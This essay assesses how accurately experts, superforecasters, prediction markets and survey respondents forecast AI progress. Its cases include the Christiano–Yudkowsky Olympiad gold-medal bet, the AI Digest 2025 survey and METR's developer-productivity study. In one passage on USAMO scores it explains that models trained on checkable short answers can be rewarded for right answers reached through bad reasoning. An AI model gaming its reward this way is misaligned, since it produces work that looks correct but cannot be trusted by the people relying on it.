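If the four results were independent, they would be strong evidence for the experts. The ratios in the table multiply to about 65, so a reader who began undecided between the two groups would then favour the experts by about 65 to one.

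But AI results are often correlated, so multiplying the probabilities exaggerates the experts' lead. Suppose all four results depend on whether language models improve much faster than people expected in 2022, and any model good enough to win an Olympiad gold medal will also do very well on the three benchmarks. Then the chance of all four results together is the chance of the hardest one, the gold medal, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. The results would then favour the experts by about 3.7 to one, however many easier benchmarks the organisers add.

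The true figure is between 3.7 and 65, and probably near the lower end. GPT-4 set the MMLU record in Steinhardt's second round, and a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics set the MATH record. The systems that reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 were also general-purpose language models. AI did worse than forecast on only one benchmark in Steinhardt's first round, which involved altered images, an area where language models were not the main source of progress. In newer benchmarks, Epoch AI found that scores on FrontierMath and the computer-use benchmark OSWorld are quite strongly correlated with scores on three coding-heavy benchmarks, perhaps because all of them reflect the same underlying capability.

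The forecasts also had a common cause in low expectations for training budgets. XPT participants predicted how much developers would spend on training AI models, and *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their answers with Epoch AI's estimates. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending would grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and the experts' by 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch AI's estimate was 34% to 91.4%. At 11% a year, a budget grows by less than a quarter in two years, while at 91.4% it more than triples. Forecasters who expect budgets to stay nearly flat will underestimate progress on every benchmark where larger models do better, so this one error can make all four forecasts wrong.

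It is also unclear how many AI specialists contributed to the experts' numbers. So few answered the spending questions that the comparison had to pool them with experts from other fields and general experts on existential risk. The institute's figures for the four AI results come from people forecasting in their own field, but that group was probably small too, and a few well-informed people could have shifted its figures.

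### The other questions

Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between a median forecaster and one slightly above average. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. If the experts were more accurate on AI, the superforecasters were presumably more accurate on other topics.

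Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, the experts by more. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

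In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. The experts may have done better on AI because they understood it better. Or people who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, which would make their forecasts more accurate whenever the technology speeds up. If AI experts have real insight, they should also beat superforecasters on milestones that AI fails to reach on time, by giving those a lower probability, whereas if they are just optimistic, they should do worse on those. The four results in the table can't distinguish the explanations, because all four came faster than expected.

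Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This result is weaker evidence about AI than it might seem, because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and predicting no change works well for those. It would have done badly on MATH, where the record went from 7% to 50% in one announcement.

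The educated members of the public who answered the same questions did far worse than either group, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile. Some knowledge or forecasting skill clearly helps, though it is hard to say which helps more.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, an improvement more than five times the gap between experts and superforecasters. Combining many people's forecasts would therefore improve accuracy much more than choosing one group over the other. The median did not beat the algorithm that extended past trends, though there was weak evidence that it beat the one that predicted no change.

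However, taking the median does little to correct the errors that matter most for AI. It works when some forecasts are too high and others too low, so the errors cancel. When almost everyone underestimates progress, the median is too low, as it was for Hypermind's crowd on MMLU two years in a row.

The institute also found that participants who gave high probabilities to catastrophes by 2100 were about as accurate on the short-term questions as those who gave low ones. The correlations between these probabilities and accuracy were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

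### Does expecting human-level AI soon help?

People who expect human-level AI within a few years could be better at forecasting next year's benchmarks because they understand how fast the field is moving, or worse because they get carried away. The AI Digest's 2025 survey can be used to test this because its 421 respondents also said when they expected high-level machine intelligence. The survey defined this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

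Epoch AI divided the respondents into those who expected it by 2030 and those who expected it later. The early group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, for example on FrontierMath. But on the five benchmarks related to AI research, the two groups were about equally accurate. The mean accuracy score (higher is better) was −0.014 for the early group and +0.059 for the late group, and the medians were +0.023 and +0.088. These differences are small compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2.

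The late group's slight lead has a p-value of 0.39, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this big about 39% of the time if the two groups were equally good. The p-value implies that the true difference in means plausibly lies between about 0.09 in favour of the early group and 0.24 in favour of the late group. That rules out a large advantage for either group on these benchmarks.

This finding is weak evidence about other years, because the test treats the respondents as separate observations when they were all forecasting the same five benchmark results. On most of those benchmarks, the median forecast was fairly close to the actual result. When the result falls in the middle of a group's forecasts, the optimists and pessimists miss by similar amounts in opposite directions, so neither can be much more accurate than the other. In a year like the one that ended in June 2022, the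 people with high forecasts would have been much more accurate.

The survey also had few real sceptics, so it mostly compares people who expect high-level machine intelligence very soon with people who expect it fairly soon. Half of the respondents expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040, whereas the researchers in the 2019 survey, taken together, gave it a 50% chance by 2060.

Forecasters can also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued publicly that human-level AI will take several decades. The 2019 survey showed a similar pattern. Its respondents expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had, but the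 researchers who took part in both years moved their date for human-level AI later, from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*. That group was small, so the exact size of the shift means little.

Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Their observation concerns longer-term forecasts, but it fits LEAP's finding that profession explains little of the disagreement.

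People who know AI and also have a lot of forecasting practice may predict AI milestones better. On the AI Digest's leaderboard, Ajeya Cotra, who does research on forecasting AI, finished 3rd out of 421, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, finished 14th. Both have that combination, as Steinhardt did when he did well in 2023. But three people are weak evidence, especially as Epoch AI picked out the first two after the results were in. None of the contests so far has compared a whole group of such people with specialists who don't forecast and superforecasters who don't follow AI.

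## Why did forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal differ so much?

The XPT's experts and superforecasters gave different odds of an Olympiad gold medal, but other forecasters documented their reasons better. Two of them debated the question publicly in November 2021, and traders bet on it until July 2025.

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems over two days, with 4.5 hours for each day's three. Contestants write proofs, and human graders score each proof from 0 to 7 points. About 8% of contestants get gold, so the score needed for gold depends on how everyone else did. Greg Burnham, who previewed the 2025 contest for Epoch AI (2025), found that four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, and that the other seven years required five.

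### Eight per cent against sixteen

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for two decades, disagreed about whether AI progress is smooth enough to forecast from trends. Christiano thought it mostly was, and Yudkowsky expected jumps. They had trouble finding a prediction about the next few years on which they disagreed, and the Olympiad was the best they found. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the probability that an AI built before the contest would win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

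Christiano had started much lower, saying early in the exchange that the milestone was significantly more than five years away and giving gold in 2024 about a 1% chance. Then he read through ten past papers and judged whether a very impressive automated theorem prover might win gold on each. Gold seemed unlikely on four, tough but possible on four, and imaginable on two. He had forgotten how often solving four problems is enough, and an AI would get several tries, one of which might fall in a lucky year. Without seeing any new AI result, he raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem on a paper.

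Yudkowsky spent less time on his estimate. He suspected that theorem provers were still missing some key idea, as Go programs had been before AlphaGo, and said he would not be surprised by shocking headlines in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. When somebody mentioned that Metaculus put the chance of the milestone by 2025 at about 8%, with a median date of 2039, he doubled the 8% to get his own estimate. He also doubted that anyone can reliably rule out an AI result more than about two years ahead, which is a reason to avoid very low probabilities on any such question.

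One forecast came from judging how hard the problems were, and the other from a general belief that AI is hard to predict. Neither man extended a trend. Christiano wrote that the bet provided little evidence about that method, "since we have ~no trend to extrapolate". Few people had put money into theorem proving, and nobody had a series of scores leading up to Olympiad problems.

With so little evidence, other people's forecasts varied widely. One reader of Christiano's post said 30%, based only on an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. Another believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. A third opened a market on Manifold, where a trader pushed the price from 58% down to 40% and called that a great bet, though he complained that it would tie up his play money for years. The XPT's forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% came later that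 year.

### One bit, or an eighth of a bit

Christiano also wrote down in advance how much credit each of them should get, measured in bits, as in the log score. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one bit, because he had given that outcome twice Christiano's probability. If none did, Christiano would get about 0.13 bits, because their probabilities for that outcome were 92% and 84%. Christiano would therefore need to win about eight such bets to make up for losing one.

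One bit isn't much, and the expected gain from the bet was smaller. If the right probability was 8%, Christiano could expect to gain about 0.04 bits (0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1). If it was 16%, Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05 bits. They would have needed 20 to 25 separate bets like this before either could expect to be one bit ahead. Christiano wished for a bigger portfolio of bets.

Christiano first suggested that observers who trusted the two equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. A reader objected that this was far too strong for a question neither had thought much about, and that 5% more would be closer. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote.

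He did think a gold medal would be important evidence about AI. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and to take the result as a sign that his error bars were too narrow. But if two people both thought an event unlikely, it can be important evidence about the technology without being much evidence about which of them forecasts better.

### Silver

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of that year's six problems, scoring 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A specialised system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the fourth, a geometry problem.

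The details supported both camps. One of the three problems AlphaProof solved was problem 6, which almost no human contestant solved. But Burnham found AlphaProof's proof uninteresting, a long case-by-case argument that no mathematician would want to read. AlphaProof failed both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, where there is often no way to reach an answer by such laborious methods. Google also let it run for several days, while human contestants get 4.5 hours per session.

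This was close to what Christiano had expected from a successful AI. In a note on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, written before the 2025 contest, he said his main worry had been a fairly traditional theorem prover solving the easiest problems, the geometry and certain kinds of equation, in a year when 28 points were enough for gold. He thought such a system would win gold in 10% to 20% of years.

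In his note, Christiano gave several reasons why his forecast had been too low. He had competed at the Olympiad in 2008, and he called his first estimates a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He suspected that he then kept his final number down because he wanted to look consistent. Yudkowsky had also picked the subject on which they most disagreed, which created a selection effect. Still, Christiano did not attribute most of the miss to these biases. Public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

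Christiano's forecast of a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem did better. He had written that the hardest problem would usually be problem 6, but would be problem 3 if that was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. This was the case in 2024. AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3, so it would not have met his condition even without the time limit. In 2025 the hardest problem was problem 6, and no AI solved it. Yudkowsky never gave a number for the hardest problem, so Christiano gets no credit against him for this forecast.

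### Under 5%, and then 49%

The next big piece of evidence came from the USAMO, the national contest that helps select the American Olympiad team. It has the same format as the Olympiad and is about as difficult. When researchers gave the March 2025 problems to the leading language models, the models scored under 5%.

That was puzzling, because the same models did very well on contests with numerical answers. The likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning on math problems with short answers that a program can check. A model can then be rewarded for reaching the right answer through bad reasoning, which would earn almost no credit from an Olympiad grader.

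The scores then climbed quickly. In early April, Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25%. On 20 May, Google announced that Deep Think, a version of the same model that reasons for longer, had reached 49%. Gold at the 2025 Olympiad later required 83%. A forecaster in June could emphasize either the tenfold rise in two months or how far the best score still was from gold.

Traders disagreed about how much existing test results mattered. In Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, a market on the 2025 contest alone, one trader cited the result of under 5% as a reason for doubt. Another answered that it mattered little, because a system like AlphaProof has to produce formal proofs and so cannot make that kind of mistake, and bought 500 mana of "Yes". A third cited Gemini's 25% and bought 150 more. The sceptic replied that Gemini was tested two weeks after the contest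 that supplied the problems, and questioned what could be concluded from a model that did so much better than those released before it, hinting that it might have seen the problems.

Forecasters who doubted AI would win gold had other reasons too. One bet 500 mana on "No" because he thought the mathematician Terence Tao had implied in an interview that AI could not solve the problems in 4.5 hours, and he guessed that Tao had inside information. Another thought that people proposing problems would test them on a language model and change them until it failed. Someone else replied that the jury picks problems to test students and has no reason to think about AI.

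Earlier that year, a trader on Manifold's market about the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet asked what the case for "No" even was, given how close DeepMind seemed. The reply was that AlphaProof couldn't do combinatorics, had arguably been lucky with problem 6, and had needed days.

Forecasters on both sides usually knew the same facts but disagreed about which system the question was about. Those thinking of AlphaProof saw a system that had narrowly missed gold and had a year to improve, so they considered the USAMO scores irrelevant. Forecasters thinking of language models treated those scores, which were poor, as the best evidence available. Hardly anyone seems to have expected a language model to win gold first.

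### Where the prices stood

On Manifold, the price of the 2025 market fell as more people joined, from 77% with 52 traders to 52% with 216. It was 38% in mid-June 2025 or later, when there were 318 traders. The market on the bet fell from 82% early in the year to 45% at one point before the contest. After the result, traders remembered prices between about 26% and 40% in the last days, and one of them blamed the labs' silence, as none had said it was going to try.

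Real-money prices were lower for much of this time. In the spring of 2025, a "Yes" contract in Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* cost 30 cents, and a Manifold trader noted the gap between 30% there and 70% on Manifold. The prices may have differed because the contracts covered different questions, rather than because people are more careful with real money. Another trader suggested that the real-money contracts were about an open-source AI. Kalshi's rules relied on the committee of the IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest that required the winning AI to be open source. So did the rules for Polymarket's contract, which had about $1 million of trading according to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*.

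Metaculus users were also forecasting an open-source system. Their median forecast was 2039 when Christiano and Yudkowsky made their bet. By the time 281 people had answered Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, the median was July 2026, with a 25% chance of a date after October 2028.

Burnham made the most detailed forecast shortly before the contest, with separate estimates for AlphaProof and for language models. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, mostly by grinding through a favourable set of problems. He gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver, but only a 5% chance that one would either find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, which are usually the hardest.

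### Thirty-five points, twice

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 for 35 points, exactly the score needed for gold. Two days later Google announced that an advanced version of Deep Think had earned the same score on the same five problems (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Both models worked in ordinary language, without tools or the internet, within the contest's time limits.

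The market price on the bet jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and Christiano later conceded. People inside OpenAI had also thought the result unlikely. Noam Brown, a researcher there, said that his colleague Alexander Wei, who led the work, had taken an idea few believed in and got a result fewer thought possible. At an OpenAI Forum event, Mark Chen said the company's models had been at roughly bronze level a year earlier.

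In *TheBayesian's Shortform*, the Manifold trader TheBayesian (2025) found a gold medal more or less surprising depending on the method. A gold medal for Google was not very surprising, because the problems were unusually easy and the previous year's AlphaProof might have solved them too. A gold medal for a general language model was much more puzzling, because the best public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had just scored 31% on the same exam.

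Some people then argued that the gold medal had been predictable. One person replying to TheBayesian started from METR's 80% time horizon for OpenAI's o3, which was 20 minutes. They allowed nine months for o3's age and the gap between labs' internal and released models, and assumed that the horizon doubled every three months, which put it at 160 minutes by July. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so this person concluded that gold was no surprise.

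A commenter on *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* used the same doubling time and reached the opposite conclusion. Deep Think had scored about 50% on the USAMO in May. Going from 50% to 80% takes roughly a fourfold increase in time horizon, at least on software tasks. That is two doublings, or six months, and only two months had passed. The commenter was rightly sceptical of predictions made after the event. Both calculations apply a measure of software work to mathematics, and someone who already knows the result can choose a starting point that produces it.

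### Does it matter how the labs ran the test?

Tao objected that people talk about a task as either within AI's reach or beyond it, when AI capability can vary by orders of magnitude depending on the resources an AI gets and how its makers report the result. He asked readers to imagine changing the Olympiad's rules for human teams. The students might get several days per problem, work together, or have a leader who rewrites the questions in an easier form. The leader might submit only the best of six attempts, or quietly withdraw a team that had failed. Students who would struggle to get bronze under normal rules might reliably get gold under some of these changes. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the lab had not disclosed before the contest.

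This is a good reason not to rank the two labs' models against each other or against the students. It matters less for the forecasts, because Christiano had already considered most of it. His note required the AI to finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours and submit a single proof, although it could write many candidates and choose among them itself. A company could not make many attempts and report only the one that worked, or adjust the system after seeing the problems. He was willing to accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. OpenAI had three former medallists mark each proof until they agreed. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's proofs, so the milestone doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI.

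Christiano's terms covered whether any AI would win gold and could not account for teams that quietly withdrew. A lab that tried and failed had no reason to say so, and forecasters have to allow for that. Labs also had little reason to announce an attempt before they knew the result, so a trader who took the silence of early July as a sign that nobody was trying was reading too much into it.

### Was it just an easy paper?

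In Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Burnham argued against reading much into the result. He relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who scores medium-hard problems at 30 and "brutal" ones at 50.

| 2025 problem | Subject | Chen's rating | OpenAI and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
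| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but this one had only one hard problem, which was very hard. In Chen's data, which go back to 2000, only one other exam had five problems rated 25 or lower. AI had already solved harder problems than these. Deep Think solved a USAMO problem rated 30 in May, and AlphaProof solved one rated 40 the year before. The exam therefore had no problems between those AI could already solve and one far out of its reach. Burnham also read the proofs and found that the models had mostly done the obvious thing at each step, as human contestants did.

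He conceded that the models had made one real advance, in reliability. They had a single submission for each problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in a format that no program can check automatically.

That concession matters more than it seems to, because winning gold in 2025 required reliability. Easy problems raise everyone's marks, which raises the score needed for gold. That year it took five complete solutions, so a model that lost a single point on any of them would have got silver. Burnham himself had called medals a fickle metric for this reason.

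The ratings also measure difficulty for people, which differs from difficulty for AI. Problem 1 was the easiest on the paper for humans. It takes one insight about which lines must cover the side of a triangle, which Chen's solution covers in one sentence. None of the public models tested on it solved it. The two experimental models did, but they used paragraphs of algebra where a person would just look at the picture. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 and failed one rated 35. A rating of 5 to 25 is therefore only rough evidence that AI could already solve a problem.

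The easy paper matters more for the bet. In a simplified example with one contest and invented numbers, two forecasters agree that there is a 15% chance of an easy paper. One gives AI a 40% chance of gold on an easy paper and 2% on any other, or about 8% overall. The other gives it 50% and 10%, or 16% overall. Judged by the overall forecasts alone, a gold favours the second forecaster by about 2 to 1, which is one bit. But if the paper was easy, the gold favours the second forecaster by only 50 to 40, which is about a third of a bit. The rest of the bit was luck in the problems, which neither of them could foresee.

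How much of this applies to Christiano and Yudkowsky depends on what counts as easy. Christiano had in mind a lucky year in which four solutions would be enough for gold, but 2025 required five. He had also expected the threat to come from a theorem prover, but a general language model won gold instead, and one of the five problems it solved was in combinatorics. An easy exam alone wouldn't explain a result so different from what he described, so Yudkowsky probably deserves most of his bit. But Yudkowsky's forecast contained no description that the result could confirm. He had guessed at a missing idea in theorem proving, whereas OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing power at the time of answering.

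Burnham's own forecasts show how an unusual exam can undermine a careful forecasting question. His 70% forecast for AlphaProof could not be resolved because the result Google announced came from Deep Think. He also gave a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, and two language models solved problem 3. His forecast was meant to be about a hard problem, but this problem 3 was one that "cracks if you 'just do what's obvious'".

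An AI winning the gold medal soon became unremarkable. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Burnham asked Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, for the hardest problem that AI could solve. Litt started from the baseline that every frontier model had "basically" won gold at the last Olympiad.

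## Where did forecasts come close, and where did they expect too much?

An AI won Olympiad gold sooner than most forecasters expected, and the MATH record also jumped sooner than expected in 2022. But some forecasts from the same years were almost exact, and in other cases people expected far too much of AI, so forecasters can't correct their errors simply by expecting more.

The forecasts in this section all come from one survey by the AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI. At the end of 2024, it asked people to forecast eleven results for the end of 2025, from benchmark scores to company revenue.

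### The AI Digest survey

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) kept the survey for *AI 2025 Forecasts* open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. They say they advertised it on Twitter, through a mailing list and among their own contacts. After filtering the data, they had 421 respondents, who could skip any question.

According to Epoch AI, 73% of the respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though four in five of those had at most five years of it. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction. These views are common in the AI safety community, but the survey doesn't measure what a typical AI researcher expected. It is more useful for testing whether people with high expectations of AI expect too much.

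Five of the questions were about the benchmarks RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as fine-tuning the language model GPT-2. A score of 0 means no improvement on the supplied code, and a score of 1 means matching an expert's reference solution. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests everyday computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document.

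Respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lastly, they forecast the share of Americans who mention computers or technology when Gallup asks them in polls to name the country's most important problem.

Some respondents gave an 80% interval as well as a median. The last column shows how many of those intervals contained the outcome.

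| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Company revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
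| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The SWE-bench median was 7 points too high, and those for OSWorld and Cybench were 13 and 20 points too low. Revenue was nearly twice its median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its own.

### Why the benchmark forecasts missed

A few dozen respondents explained their answers. On Cybench, many of them said the tasks were hard but didn't consider where the existing trend in scores would lead. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking benchmark because such scores would attract scrutiny.

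The respondents had also started from a baseline that was too low. The organisers told them that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If the median respondent had added the same 27 points to the correct score, the forecast would have been 72%, and the error would have been half as large.

On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that coding problems suit models trained to reason at length, and that companies work hard on this benchmark because they use it to advertise new models. They also expected the score to follow an S-curve, rising quickly through the middle and levelling off near 90%, where some benchmarks stop being informative because the remaining questions are faulty.

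Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that the score stopped at 81%. Faulty questions probably make up only 5% to 10% of the benchmark, so they don't explain why it stopped there. Together, different models had solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved that many.

The starting score may partly explain the overshoot here too. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it had solved 71.7% of the problems. Some respondents reasoned from that figure, but it came from the best of five attempts, and the survey allowed only one. The best score that counted in December 2024 was 62%. Starting ten points too high could easily make a forecast seven points too high, although other respondents had seen the older figure of 55%.

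The scenario *AI 2027* contained a similar mistake. It predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

### A good median from two wrong groups

The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath looks like its most accurate, at 40% against an outcome of 40.7%, but forecasts rose sharply after OpenAI announced o3. Before then, the best score was 2%, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30 points too low. OpenAI then reported 24% for o3, which was already above that median with a year to go. People who answered after the announcement had a median about 10 points too high.

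The median FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because of when people answered the survey. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 forecasters answered before o3 was announced and 275 answered after. If the survey had closed a month earlier, the median would have been about 10%, another large underestimate.

Epoch AI's reviewer of the survey had also forecast scores that were too high after seeing o3. In May 2025, the reviewer expected scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half are at graduate level, so a model that could solve most of the graduate problems might score close to 75%. But those levels don't separate the problems AI can solve from the ones it can't, partly because a model can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem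 from an informal argument.

The RE-Bench median was nearly exact too, but many of the answers behind it were poor. Some people forecast more than 1.82, the highest average score that the survey's background material implied was possible. Several who forecast less than 0.9 called their answer a naive guess. These errors roughly cancelled. They cancelled less well on OSWorld, perhaps because many respondents thought the tasks required a model to understand images of the screen. Few people knew at the time that a model can do much of the benchmark without looking at the screen.

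### Revenue nearly doubled the forecast

The forecasters had good data on revenue but still did badly on that question. Some may have forecast revenue for the whole of 2025 instead of December's revenue times twelve, which would be much higher. Of the 33 people who explained their forecast, nine referred to annualised revenue, two clearly meant the full year, and the rest were vague. A misreading also wouldn't matter much to anyone who multiplied the organisers' starting figure.

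That figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- or threefold. Even a threefold increase from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

The respondents could have come closer by extrapolating the revenue figures on the survey page. OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, and Anthropic's from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024. At those growth rates, OpenAI would have reached about $18 billion by December 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion. The total of $24 billion is a fifth below the actual figure, while the median forecast was nearly half below it.

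Forecasters who multiplied the total by a single growth factor missed that the smaller company was growing much faster, though the right calculation is easier to pick in hindsight and there was no guarantee that such growth would continue. OpenAI ended the year at about $20 billion, more than the median respondent expected from all three companies combined. Anthropic and xAI together made up the other $10 billion or so, up from about $1 billion a year earlier.

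On public concern, Epoch AI suspects that forecasters didn't think hard about the numbers and chose round ones like 1% or 2%. The few who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and AI safety worries to attract much more attention than they did.

The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models on cybersecurity, 65% on model autonomy and 30% on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to conclude much. On weapons, many respondents had argued that models would not invent new threats, but overlooked that meaningful help to novices with known threats would also justify a higher rating.

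### Were the ranges wide enough?

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 intervals contained the outcome, which is almost perfect calibration. For revenue and public concern, only 65% of the 222 intervals did.

The benchmark figure probably overstates how well calibrated the forecasters were. When an outcome falls in the middle of most forecasts, nearly everyone's interval contains it, even if the intervals are too narrow. This happened on RE-Bench, where 87% of intervals contained the outcome. Many forecasters also miss together when the outcome is far from the middle, as on Cybench, so five benchmarks are only a small test. Only about a third of respondents gave a valid interval, and they may be more careful than the rest.

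For revenue, 42% of the intervals missed the outcome, more than twice the share expected from a calibrated group. The respondents were too sure that revenue would grow at a familiar rate.

### Individuals and one detailed scenario

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, submitted her answers a week before the o3 announcement. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she says she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath and greatly underestimated revenue, which she thought would reach about $17 billion. She calls this "the reverse of the conventional wisdom", which is that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be.

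Her explanation of why her revenue forecast was wrong shows how hard it can be to learn from a mistake. At first she thought she had misread the question as asking about total revenue in 2025, which did turn out to be very close to $17 billion. Then she realised that she must have produced her forecast by multiplying the organisers' starting figure, so the misreading wouldn't have changed her answer.

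Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, finished 10th, 16th and 41st of the 413 ranked forecasters. They outperformed most forecasters on Cybench and public concern but lost points by expecting too much progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

The group's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was a much more detailed forecast than the survey. The group later compared each measurable prediction with what happened and estimated that, by early 2026, progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. It had predicted $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company, and OpenAI made about $20 billion. But it had expected a company to reach a $500 billion valuation by June 2025, and OpenAI reached it in October.

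The 65% depends on how the forecasters combined their predictions. Counting each prediction equally would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they didn't want these to dominate. The result for METR's time horizon depends on which of their forecasts they compare it with. The time horizon grew slightly faster than a typical run of their model had implied, but only 66% as fast as the curve in their published graph, which contained an error.

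A later update from the AI Futures Project puts progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This assessment leaves out some older predictions, so it is not strictly comparable with the 65%, and the omission may explain part of the apparent acceleration. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that coding progress did speed up in early 2026, by more than the project had expected. The project's largest error was about public concern, as it was for many of the survey's respondents.

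### Experts expected a speed-up and METR measured a slowdown

Benchmarks test AI on its own, but METR wanted to know how much AI helps people with real work. Experts in two fields made forecasts before anyone knew the answer.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known software projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks they already wanted to do, which took about two hours each on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and were then randomly assigned to do it with AI allowed or not allowed. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools between February and June 2025.

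The programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. The 34 economics experts surveyed expected a 39% cut, and the 54 machine learning experts expected 38%. The tasks took 19% *longer* with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so even the direction of the forecasts was wrong.

Becker and colleagues gave the experts detailed information about the design, the software projects and the programmers' experience with AI. They also paid most of the experts up to $50 depending on accuracy, but the payment fell slowly as errors grew, so an expert who forecast a 38% cut would still have received about $20.

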